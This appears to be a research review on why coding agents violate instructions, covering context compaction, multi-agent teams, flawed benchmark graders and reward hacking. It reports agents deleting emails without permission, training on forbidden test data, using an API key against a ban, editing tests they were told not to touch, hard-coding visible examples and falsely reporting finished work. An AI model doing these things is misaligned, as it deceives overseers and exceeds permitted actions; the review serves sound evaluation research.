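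In the earlier shop example, a context file is worth its cost if the developer cares about the changelog and the comments, but the developer should not expect it to make the export command more likely to work.

### When the user changes the code

Some conflicts arise after the work has started. Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Touch*, report that users changed the code themselves in 59.0% of the sessions in SWE-chat, a collection of real exchanges with coding agents. To test how agents cope, they had a model write a small, plausible edit for each of 200 bug-fixing tasks. The edits conflicted with the correct fix and changed seven lines on average. When the agent reached the relevant code, the test system applied the edit and sent a message presenting it as the user's work. It did this up to three times in a run.

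Across nine models, the share of tasks solved fell by an average of 7.7 percentage points when a simulated user interfered. GPT-5.5 lost 1.3 points and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 1.8, while Qwen3-Coder-480B lost 16.5. MiniMax M2.7 ranked third when working alone and eighth when the simulated user interfered.

Conflicting edits lowered the average score of seven models by 7.2 points, while harmless edits changed it by only 0.1 points, so the interruption itself was not the problem. The wording of the message was not the problem either. In a trial with four models, silent edits lowered every model's score, by as much as 9.5 points, while messages without edits changed scores by between -2 and +3 points.

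Tan and colleagues then examined failed runs on tasks that the same model usually solved without interference. In 63.3% of them, the conflicting code was still active at the end. Claude Opus 4.8, by contrast, revised or removed the user's edit in 79.3% of its failed runs, but often replaced it with something incorrect.

It is debatable whether keeping the edit is a failure to follow instructions. The task asks for a fix, but a message in the user's name announces a change that prevents it. Many developers would want the agent to leave their code alone and point out the problem. SWE-Touch scores only the final tests, so an agent that did this would get the same result as one that never noticed the conflict.

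The strongest models may also be less robust than these figures suggest. On 25 longer tasks from another benchmark, DeepSWE, Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 56% to 46% and GPT-5.5 from 64% to 56%, though each drop amounts to only two or three tasks.

### What a summary leaves out

Compaction can remove a rule from the context. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied this on long tasks in OpenCode. In ProgramBench, one of the benchmarks used, an agent must rebuild a program that it can run but whose code it cannot read. The prompt includes three rules against cheating: the agent must not copy the original program, must not use the internet, and must write an original implementation.

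On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, and the tenth left out 1.93. The model writes each summary from a context that begins with the previous summary, so a rule missing from one summary can't reappear in later ones. All the models had been asked to preserve constraints, but the average number of rules dropped per summary varied widely, from 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

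But earlier and more frequent compaction barely changed the task scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. An agent can recover most of what it needs to know about its progress by reading its own files, but a rule from the prompt may not be written anywhere else. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps whatever it needs to continue the task. An agent can continue without a rule against copying, so the summary may omit it even though the agent needs it to do the task correctly.

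Salle and colleagues found the same bias in real sessions. They extracted 269 constraints from 44 SWE-chat sessions and checked whether the next summary kept them. Summaries lost 6.2% of requirements about what to build, 35.9% of instructions about how to work, and 36.8% of limits on what the agent should do or touch. In the shop example, a summary would probably keep "last month's orders only" but would be much more likely to drop "do not edit the existing tests".

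These figures describe the summaries rather than agents' behavior. In the ProgramBench runs, cheating began before the first compaction, so it can't have started because compaction dropped a rule.

### From a lost rule to a broken one

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested whether agents behave differently after losing a rule. Each scenario gave the agent a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, and later a request that would break it. Seven models never broke the rule while the full conversation was in context, but they broke it in 30% of runs after compaction.

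Chen ran a further test on one model, GLM-5.1, which broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary omitted it. When Chen put the rule back into the same summary, violations fell to zero. This is strong evidence that the missing rule caused the violations, rather than the loss of other details.

Compaction increased violations most for rules that a model could not have guessed. Violations rose by 50 points for company-specific policies but by only 6 points for general safety norms, such as not destroying a live database. Chen used very short summaries and ended every scenario with a request for the forbidden action, so the 30% figure shouldn't be taken as an everyday rate.

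Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, found a similar effect with a less direct prompt. They asked an agent running gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. It deleted nothing before compaction. Afterward, it deleted emails without permission in 30 of 100 sessions when it received a message such as "continue". In 28 of those 30, the summary had omitted the instruction to wait.

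How often a rule survives depends heavily on the setting. In Wang and colleagues' main tests, summaries and other shortening methods kept only 17% of rules on average, whereas Salle and colleagues found that 81% survived in real coding sessions. Wang and colleagues mostly used smaller open models and put each rule at the start of a long, mostly unrelated conversation. Rules survived more often when they were closer to the end or when the conversation was shorter. In one setup, starting the rule with "This is an important constraint" raised its survival rate from 9.1% to 22.0%.

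### Why a visible rule can lose influence

Agents also break rules that are still in the context. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, gave models eight formatting rules early in a debugging conversation and tested them again after 5 to 25 turns. Mistral Large 3 included a required incident number in every reply, but its compliance with a ban on bullet points fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16.

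Gamage attributes this to attention dilution, the idea that an early rule has less influence as more text follows it. Failures increased with the number of tokens, while the number of turns made little difference, which is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

The difference between requirements and bans may have a simpler cause. Each reply that includes the incident number gives the model another example to copy, while a reply without bullet points contains nothing to remind it of the ban. The pattern also has exceptions. Gemma 4 31B, one of the four models for which Gamage tracked individual rules, hardly ever broke a rule. Compliance with McMillan's `// @tracked` comment fell even though the comment was a requirement.

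### Repeating and preserving rules

The simplest remedy is to repeat the rule. In Wang and colleagues' inbox experiment, repeating it in the first message after compaction cut the number of sessions with unauthorized deletions from 30 to 13. In those 13 sessions, the agent broke the rule right after being reminded of it, so having the rule in context is not always enough.

When Chen copied the rule word for word into the context after every compaction, violations fell from 30% to zero across the seven models. This used about 47 tokens. Placing the rule in the system prompt, which the harness did not compact, also prevented the increase in violations.

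Copying works only if the harness can identify which sentences are rules. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message, extract any rules and keep them in a separate list, which the system appended to the summary. The list captured over 90% of the rules. The team then tested behavior by giving a model two possible actions, one of which broke a rule. The model chose correctly about 54% of the time with the summary alone, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and 93% to 96% of the time with the list.

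These methods repair the damage from compaction, but a well-timed reminder may help more when an agent neglects rules that are still in its context. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a harness that inserts short reminders at relevant moments, such as when an agent declares a job finished with an item still on its to-do list. In early experiments, agents complied noticeably more often when reminders were sent as user messages than as system messages.

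*OPRD* (Luo, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested reminders on 200 coding tasks with Qwen3.5-4B, a very small model. The system used each tool result to determine whether the agent needed a reminder before its next step. Agents with reminders made fewer errors in all four tracked categories, including edits beyond what the task supported.

The team then trained the model to behave as if it had received reminders, and errors fell from 446 to 222 without any reminders during the work. Some of this improvement came from the 8,000 successful coding runs that the model also trained on. Many of the errors were poor responses to failed commands rather than broken rules.

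### Hooks and automatic checks

A model can still ignore a reminder. A hook is a small program that the harness runs at a fixed point, such as before every edit, and it can block the action. *Rebuild Dossier* (2026) describes a system for rebuilding applications that uses a hook to reject any edit to the specification folder. The need for this became clear when a weaker model read a written rule, showed that it understood it, and broke it anyway. The shop's developer could also use a hook to protect the test folder.

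Hooks can miss violations, however. *ActPlane* (2026) tested enforcement methods on 190 simulated records of agent work, based on 38 rules from real projects. Three methods each caught only 34% to 40% of violations, including matching commands against forbidden patterns, as hooks in Claude Code commonly do. ActPlane's own method, which monitors actions at the operating-system level, caught 77.2%.

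Most of the difference came from indirect violations. For example, a hook might block the editing tool from changing a test but miss a script that the agent writes and runs to make the same change. Hooks also suit only rules that a program can easily check, such as "do not edit the tests", and not rules like "keep the design simple".

Many recommendations go further than this evidence. According to *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, the companies that make coding agents describe context files as advice and recommend hooks for hard limits. McMillan recommends hooks that repeat a rule during the session and automatic checks on the finished code, but tested neither. *ZORO* (2026) argues that developers need enforcement more than better wording, because they have less trouble expressing their rules than trusting agents to follow them. *ContextCov* (2026) proposes converting the sentences of a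 context file into automatic checks. These ideas are sensible, but researchers need to measure how much they reduce violations in ordinary projects.

### A safety lead for teams of agents

When several agents share a job, they can fail to follow an instruction because it falls outside everyone's part of the work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, a manager and eight coders all running the same model. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. The data made it impossible to meet both goals, so the results show which one the agents sacrificed.

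Teams running Claude Mythos Preview had a catch rate 59 percentage points lower than a single agent with the same model. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Claude Opus 4.6, but about 5 and 1 for two less capable models. The table shows how much each change improved on the ordinary team, pooled over all five models.

| Change | Additional sepsis cases caught, in percentage points |
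|---|---|
| Group chat for all agents | 12.5 (not statistically significant) |
| Written safety specification | 15.2 |
| Named safety lead | 26.4 |
| Safety lead and specification together | 31.8 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 |

The manager made one of the eight coders the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole system and allowed to change any file. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

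Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. Using a model to read the trajectories, they found that teams tested the complete program less often than single agents, noticed fewer harmful results and were less likely to fix them. Controlling statistically for these three behaviors reduced the single agent's advantage from 24.1 points to 3.9. The written specification did not change these behaviors much and seems to have worked by making each coder more cautious.

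On a second task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation while attracting views, teams scored 3 to 17 points lower than single agents on safety. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap this time, so a model's result on one task does not predict its result on another. The lead and specification together brought every model except Claude Opus 4.6 to within a few points of a single agent, but each alone helped inconsistently, and this evidence came only from Claude models. The gains also involved tradeoffs because the two goals conflicted in both tasks. For example, a team that caught more sepsis cases also spent more per patient.

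## Incomplete specifications and faulty graders

The agents in the previous experiments had received the rules they lost or neglected. Agents can also fail because nobody told them about a requirement, or because the grader rejects work that follows the instructions. A score doesn't distinguish these cases from disobedience or poor code, so some apparent agent failures are due to the task's instructions or grader.

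### A hidden test for an unmentioned function

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that OpenAI had engineers screen for faults in 2024. One task concerns Pylint, which checks Python code and also draws diagrams of how a program is organized. A user complained that these diagrams ignored type hints, which state what kind of value a variable should hold, and wanted to see a label like `a : String`.

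The developer who fixed the problem wrote a new function called `get_annotation`, and the tests for the fix import it by name. The bug report doesn't mention this function, and the agent can't see the tests. If the agent produces the right label using a function with another name, the tests stop with an import error before checking any diagram, and the benchmark records a failure.

*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) uses this case to illustrate a common problem. SWE-bench takes its tests from the change that originally fixed each bug. Developers wrote these tests to check that particular change, so the tests may reject other correct solutions.

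### OpenAI's two audits

OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks, choosing those that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they flagged. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited tasks.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests accepted only one way of writing the solution, as with Pylint. In another 18.8%, they checked for behavior that the description didn't mention. For example, one developer's change had fixed three bugs in SymPy, a mathematics library, but the benchmark's description covered only one. Models often fixed that bug and then failed the tests for the other two. Another 5.1% of the tasks had other flaws.

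The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that a model often failed. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, and the total could be higher because the audit left out 362 tasks.

Unstated requirements also give an advantage to models that saw the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required an `edit_only` parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for, but the model's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The research group Epoch AI now labels the older benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

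OpenAI later audited SWE-Bench Pro as well. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken, and these then went through two separate reviews. In the first, Codex agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five engineers reviewed each task and found 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation of the benchmark.

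The flaws fell into four main types:

- tests that demand an implementation detail the instructions don't specify
- instructions that omit a requirement which nobody could reasonably infer
- tests that check too little, so that an incomplete solution passes
- instructions that point toward the wrong behavior or contradict the tests

One task calls for a table of contents in an exact text format. The example in the instructions begins with one space, but the hidden tests require two, so an agent fails if it follows the instructions exactly.

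Broken tasks do not always lower scores. The top model scored 80.3%. If 30% of tasks are broken, it must have passed at least a third of them, because the sound tasks can contribute at most 70 percentage points. It may have benefited from weak tests, guessed correctly or remembered the original solution.

OpenAI has an interest in these results because its models compete on both benchmarks. But the examples come from public tasks, so outsiders can check them.

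### Flawed tasks and wrongly failed runs

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found far fewer errors in a small check. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked maintainers of three open-source projects to review 31 AI-written changes that had failed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The changes covered 27 issues, and the tests had rejected valid work on only one.

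The OpenAI and METR findings are compatible. OpenAI counted tasks whose tests could reject a correct solution, while METR counted solutions that tests had wrongly rejected. Even on a flawed task, an agent can fail because its code is wrong. OpenAI also concentrated on tasks that a model often failed, where faults are probably more common.

METR's figure is also uncertain, since one error in 27 is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%. The maintainers could also reject a working change for its style, which would hide some of the tests' errors. The share of flawed tasks is therefore a poor estimate of how many failed runs deserved to pass. Researchers have to check the runs themselves, as reviewers did with the wrongly failed FrontierPhysics runs discussed later.

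### Requirements that a good engineer would infer

No bug report states everything that matters, and experienced engineers fill many of the gaps from the surrounding code. Passing the tests is often not enough for these engineers. Maintainers in METR's study would have refused to merge roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed. They also rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their projects had accepted, and the estimate allows for this inconsistency.

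Some rejected changes broke other code or didn't fix the problem, and others ignored the project's standards. Human developers can usually revise their work after a review, but the agents got only one attempt. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents may do better.

In *SWE-RPG*, Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether agents infer requirements that a request leaves unstated. They collected 163 bug fixes and new features from 31 Python and Java projects. For each, they used the original discussion, the code and the developers' final change to reconstruct the unstated requirements, about 4.5 per task. In one task, OpenRefine, a data-cleaning tool, removed spaces around values in tab-separated files even when the user had turned this off. An unstated requirement was that the fix should not change how OpenRefine handled comma-separated files. An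 engineer who saw that both formats used the same import code would probably take care to change the behavior only for tab-separated files.

Three harnesses, each paired with six models, solved 31.5% of tasks on average. GPT-5.6 Sol classified each failed run by the earliest stage that went wrong. Failures attributed to missed requirements made up 24.5% to 46.0% of all runs, depending on the pairing. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved about as many tasks in Claude Code as in Codex, but missed requirements caused two-thirds of its failures in Claude Code (40.5% of all runs) and 44% of its failures in Codex.

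Agents were best at recovering requirements about the purpose and scope of a change. They did worse on requirements about how to structure the code and what its data should look like, with Codex recovering only about 42% of each.

These figures probably overstate how many failures a good engineer would have avoided. Zhou and colleagues worked backward from the finished change, and some requirements may be obvious only to someone who has seen it. They checked that evidence supported each requirement, but the agents did not have all of that evidence. When a run contains both requirement errors and coding errors, blaming the earliest mistake also favors requirement errors. The judge's labels matched those of human reviewers in 46 of 50 cases, so misreading the runs is a smaller concern.

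### When the examples leave out part of the request

Missing information cannot explain the main failures in *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), because the hidden cases test requirements that the instructions state. *AgentSWE* gave coding agents 25 tasks that involved building, extending or improving other agents, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. For the 20 building and extending tasks, the coding agent received a written requirement and two example cases, and it could submit versions to be scored on those examples. The benchmark then froze the finished product and tested it on six hidden cases, which covered parts of the requirement that the examples left out.

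Eleven of the products built from scratch scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples but averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. One agent had hard-coded the two example cases. The best coding agents averaged 19.1 when building a product and 31.6 when extending one.

Agents also overfitted when the task was to raise a product's score on an existing benchmark. On one such task, DeepSeek-V4-Pro made its product look for keywords and apply instructions tailored to the types of problem in the visible cases. The score rose by 59.4 points on those cases and fell by 15.1 on the hidden ones.

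An agent can score low on hidden tests without having ignored the request. The researchers traced hidden tests of newly built products, and in 58% of them the product crashed, timed out or otherwise failed a basic validity check. That suggests poor engineering or too little testing. The extension tasks provide clearer evidence of neglected instructions. In eight of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's ten runs, the finished product still violated a requirement on hidden cases after the feedback had identified that requirement as broken.

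Some agents also claimed to have finished when they had not. Their own records contradicted 6 of 42 final reports on newly built products and 3 of 19 on score improvements. In all nine contradicted reports, the agent claimed to have finished, and no report in which an agent admitted partial failure proved false. Developers therefore have more reason to check a report of complete success than one that lists what is missing.

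Examples can help even when the requirement is written down. On two tasks, going from no examples to two raised average scores by 34 and 29 points, while adding two more examples didn't raise them further. Scores also varied widely between attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5 in three attempts at the same commission, so small differences between models mean little.

### Asking for missing information

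An agent that notices a gap in its instructions can ask instead of guessing. This is useful because developers' first requests are often brief or vague, according to *SWE-INTERACT* (2026).

In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much it helps agents to ask the client questions. They adapted 100 freelance software jobs from Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agent first questioned a simulated client who knew the full requirements, then built the software without further help. The table shows the share of tasks on which the software passed every test.

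| Information available to the agent | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Initial request, with no questions allowed | 6% | 5% |
| Initial request and the client's answers | 49% | 39% |
| Complete requirements from the start | 75% | 71% |

GPT-5.6 Luna failed 94 of the 100 tasks when given only the initial request and 25 when given complete requirements, so missing information explains roughly 69 of the 94 failures. It recovered 43 of those 69 by asking questions. Of the nine models that could ask questions, GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 67% of the tasks.

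Agents sometimes misunderstood the client's answers. When Li and colleagues quizzed them afterward, the agents gave wrong answers about 2.8% to 6.4% of the requirements that the client had fully explained, depending on which of the nine models was tested. The experiment is weak evidence of whether agents would ask questions unprompted, because the instructions told them to clarify important details before starting.

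Agents ask questions much less effectively when left to decide for themselves. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took well-specified tasks and removed, blurred or contradicted three to five essential pieces of information in each. Agents usually could not notice these gaps until they had started work. They could then ask a simulated colleague, who revealed the missing information only if the question addressed a real gap.

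When given complete information, four models solved 67% to 85% of the coding tasks in at least one of three attempts. When information was missing and they had to decide what to ask, they solved 1% to 9%. They asked about only 24% to 36% of the gaps.

Pass rates fall so far partly because the researchers made every gap essential and almost impossible to guess. An agent that finds each gap 35% of the time, independently of the others, would find all four in a task in about 1.5% of attempts. Everyday requests contain many gaps that an agent can fill sensibly, so these pass rates do not describe ordinary work.

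The GPT models seldom noticed that anything was missing, while Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway. On coding tasks, only 26% of Claude's questions addressed a real gap in the specification, so asking more questions would not have been enough. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, with rewards for relevant questions and penalties for irrelevant ones. After training, it asked better questions and solved more tasks, and training on database queries also helped with coding.

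How often agents ask for clarification varies greatly between models. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models underspecified office tasks and a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The ideal rate is unclear, because an agent can succeed without asking when the missing detail is harmless.

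Asking a question can cause a failure if nobody can reply. *LIFESEARCH* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on web research in an automated harness that never answered questions. GPT-5.6 Sol and Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro sometimes asked a follow-up question, which could end the run before they had written a report. The same question might have improved the report if a user had been there. An agent that knows it is working alone can state its assumption and continue instead of asking.

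### When the right change is no change

Sometimes the instructions are complete but rest on a false premise, such as a report of a bug that someone has already fixed. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues at ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar.ai tested this in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026), using 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They applied the correct fix before the agent started, so the agent should have left the program alone, though it could add tests or documentation without penalty. Across five models, agents made unnecessary changes in 35% to 65% of cases.

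The wording of the request had a large effect. The table shows how often two models correctly left the program unchanged.

| Request | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report alone | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or report that it is gone | 80.5% | 88.5% |

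An agent that changes working code after being asked to edit it is following the literal instruction, so the request is partly at fault. But agents also made needless changes when they had only the bug report. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognized that the bug was gone in roughly 80% of runs with each of the last two requests, but often edited the code anyway. It made fewer changes when the request explicitly allowed it to make none. More reasoning made no significant difference in GPT-5.4 Mini.

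Permission to leave code alone made agents more likely to leave broken code unchanged. On 150 tasks, Gloaguen and colleagues applied an incorrect fix instead of a correct one, so the agent still had work to do. With only the bug report, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no change in 70.7% of these cases and GPT-5.4 Mini made none in 77.3%. With permission to leave the code alone, these rates rose to 81.3% and 93.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 left broken code alone about as often as repaired code. These 150 tasks were harder than average, but the result suggests that the permission mainly made agents more passive and did little to help them tell working code from broken code.

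A context file can also rest on a false premise. In Xu and Wu's experiment with outdated files, Claude Code at first matched the existing code in only 7.5% of its choices and Codex in 0.8%. Adding one sentence raised these shares to 94.4% and 88.3%. Both agents then reported the conflicts they found in every run, and Codex stopped rewriting working code. The agents could handle the conflict once the instructions covered it, so much of the original failure came from the instructions.

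### A test for assigning blame

A useful test is whether a competent person would have understood the requirement if given the same text and everything else the agent could use, including the code, the project's documents and anyone available to answer questions.

No engineer would guess that Pylint's tests needed a function called `get_annotation`, so the task is at fault for that failure. Most engineers would leave OpenRefine's comma-separated files alone, so an agent that changed them would be at fault. An engineer could not guess the values that Trinh and colleagues removed, but a competent one would notice that something was missing and ask, so the agent's mistake there is failing to ask.

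Competent people may also disagree, as they might over the two readings of "last month's orders" in the shop example. A fair grader would accept both readings or choose a task with clearer wording. But if the shop's existing reports all used calendar months, a careful engineer would probably find that out and do the same.

The test works best when the people applying it don't know the answer. OpenAI's engineers could see each task's tests and original solution when they judged SWE-Bench Pro, which can make a requirement look more obvious or more arbitrary. A stricter audit would ask several engineers to do the task with only the information the agent had. If nearly all of them met the requirement, the agent should have met it too. If they produced different but reasonable results, the grader should not fail an agent for choosing one of them.

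## Breaking stated rules to raise a score

A violation is hardest to excuse when the agent was given a clear rule, could have followed it, and raised its score by breaking it. Studies of reward hacking include many such cases, but they also count shortcuts that no rule forbade. An agent that copies answers from a file it finds may have cheated in the everyday sense, but it disobeyed an instruction only if someone told it to leave the file alone or to work out the answers itself.

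### Training a small model under two rules

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on AI research by having them improve a small base model's performance on a benchmark. A base model has learned to continue text but not to follow requests. Each agent had ten hours, one GPU (the kind of chip used to train AI models) and open internet access. The study paired four models with seven benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, programming and health advice, and most leading agents attempted all 28 combinations three times.

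Agents could choose their own training method and data, within two main rules. They could not train on questions or answers from the benchmark's test set, and they could not substitute another model, such as the version that the small model's maker had already trained to follow requests. The prompt stated both rules along with the goal of getting the highest possible score. It also told agents never to ask the user for feedback, and it didn't mention that anyone would check for violations.

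An agent could have raised its score a lot by breaking either rule. The makers' own versions of the models averaged 51.1% on the benchmarks, while the best agent's versions averaged 23.2%.

After each run, a judge agent running GPT-5.1 Codex read the tested agent's code and gave separate verdicts on the training data and the model. A flagged run received the base model's original score.

Rank and colleagues audited a newer group of agents and found 23 flags for using test data. Claude Opus 4.6 received 12 of them in 84 runs, including eight on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The other 11 went to four agents, including Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5 and GPT-5.3 Codex, though GPT-5.3 Codex had only one flag of substance. Gemini 3.1 Pro had none. Kimi K2.5 also broke the rule on substitute models once. After several failed attempts at training, it submitted the maker's finished version and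 disclosed this in a note in its code.

Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat, but the figures support this only weakly. Claude Opus 4.6 had both the highest score and the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. Kimi K2.5 scored less than half as much, but it broke rules on four benchmarks in 28 runs, so its rate was at least as high. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score and no flags.

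### Did the agents know they were breaking a rule?

Agents often restated the rule against training on test data as they worked, and most then obeyed it and trained on other datasets. In one run, Claude noticed that the developer's fine-tuned version of a model would do well, reread the instructions and went back to the base model.

Some violations are hard to explain as accidents. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and noted in its code that it was repeating them to overfit to the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 labeled some training examples as exact copies of test questions. These notes show that the agents had identified the data as test data, but not that they still had the rule in context. In another case, Claude Opus 4.6 made superficial changes to copied problems, which Rank and colleagues interpret as an attempt to obscure where they came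 from. This is stronger evidence that the agent still had the rule in context, because it would otherwise have had little reason to hide the source.

Other violations may have been accidental. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained three of the four small models on test data from BFCL, a benchmark that measures how well a model calls tools. The publisher had labeled the file "train" even though it held the test questions, so an agent that trusted the label would have broken the rule by mistake. Claude Opus 4.6 used a public dataset that contained problems derived from HumanEval, possibly without checking for them.

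In several runs, agents studied the benchmark and wrote new training examples that resembled it or targeted their model's errors. The prompt forbade training on test questions and answers but allowed agents to run the benchmark during development. Careful researchers could disagree about whether writing such examples and training on them broke the rule.

Some of the 23 flags are therefore clearer violations than others. The judge was also told to treat data as forbidden if its overlap with the test set was unclear, which would raise the count. But the judge read only the code, so it may have missed some violations.

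### An API key used against instructions

For some benchmarks, an OpenAI model graded the answers, so the agent had a working API key, a password that lets a program use OpenAI's models at the key owner's expense. The agent could also use the key to have a stronger model write training examples. To prevent this, Rank and colleagues added a notice to the evaluation script forbidding any use of the key except for evaluation. The practice then became much less common but did not stop.

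In one reported violation, GPT-5.1 Codex Max was training a small model for creative writing. Early in the run, it wrote that generating data with OpenAI's service was not allowed, and it switched to public datasets. Training then failed for hours, with the model producing garbled text. About seven hours in, the agent considered using the service to generate a few hundred examples, then ran a script that did so, and it didn't mention the ban again.

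Rank and colleagues think the ban had probably dropped out of the context window by then. This is plausible, since Salle and colleagues found that summaries often omit limits on what an agent may do. But the trajectory would look the same if the ban had still been in the context window and the model had not acted on it. The agent had acknowledged the rule, which would normally mean it broke the rule knowingly, but the acknowledgment came several hours before the breach.

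How often agents misused the key is unknown. The judge's instructions covered test data and substitute models but not the key.

### When the tests contradict the instructions

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) detects violations without interpreting the agent's code. It takes tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter programming problems, and alters the tests to contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that recognizes prime numbers, while a test expects it to report that 7 is not prime. An agent can pass the altered test only by breaking the instructions, so a pass counts as a violation.

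In the main experiments, the prompt told agents to follow the written instructions, to stop and explain if a test was wrong, and not to modify the tests. An agent that passed an altered task must have broken at least one of these rules, so the ideal pass rate is zero.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected test result had been changed. In a second version, the original test remained beside one that contradicted it, so an agent could pass both only by cheating. GPT-5 passed 54% of these tasks and Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%. The second version is better evidence of rule-breaking, because in the first an agent might reasonably take the changed test as a sign that it had misunderstood the instructions. GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of LiveCodeBench tasks with one changed result.

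Different models tended to break different rules. In the second version of SWE-bench, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder got over 79% of their passes mainly by editing the tests, which the prompt forbade in capital letters. GPT-5 and o3 sometimes edited the tests too, but they often left the tests unchanged and wrote code that passed them without following the instructions.

Zhong and colleagues then compared four prompts on LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests. All four banned editing the tests. The loosest told agents to implement the specification and pass all the tests, which was impossible, so what they did was partly a result of the prompt. The second did not require agents to pass the tests, but GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85% of the time. The strictest told agents to stop if they found a faulty test, explain the fault, and not tailor their code to it. With this prompt,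 GPT-5 cheated 1% of the time and o3 33%. The choice of prompt did not significantly affect scores on the original, solvable tasks.

Wording had a smaller effect on the SWE-bench tasks. The strict prompt lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. This may be partly because the agents had no good way to obey. The prompt instructed them to stop, but the harness reported each failure and required them to continue for a fixed number of turns.

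When Zhong and colleagues let agents end the run by asking for human help, GPT-5's violation rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. Agents without this option could still have kept submitting honest code that failed, so its absence does not excuse the violations. But the results suggest that adding it is a simple way to reduce them, at least for some models.

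All the models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not apply to current agents.

### Shortcuts that no rule forbade

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) instead tested agents on tasks they could do honestly but where a shortcut was easier. The tasks involved preparing data, searching logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing damaged datasets. In one, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain records in a large log. It found a file of precomputed answers that the task had not mentioned, and copied them. The answers were correct, but the benchmark counted the copying as an exploit.

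Across 13 models from 2024 and 2025, the share of runs with an exploit ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The rate for o3 was 11.8%. Fixed rules flagged exploits in records of the agents' actions. Thaman checked 50 of the flagged runs by hand and agreed that 47 contained exploits.

These rates do not measure disobedience, because they include exploits that broke no instruction. The system prompt told agents to complete the task but did not mention cheating or files to avoid, so o3 broke no stated rule when it copied the answers. Some of the other exploits did violate the task itself. The most common kind, at 31%, was skipping required work, such as reporting results for a model the agent had never trained when the task required training it.

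Among models that showed their reasoning, 72% of exploits came with an explicit rationale, which typically presented the shortcut as an efficient or practical way to finish. Giving such a rationale is different from acknowledging a rule and then breaking it. The paper's longer samples of reasoning are reconstructions of common patterns rather than transcripts, so readers can't use them to check how openly the agents discussed what they were doing.

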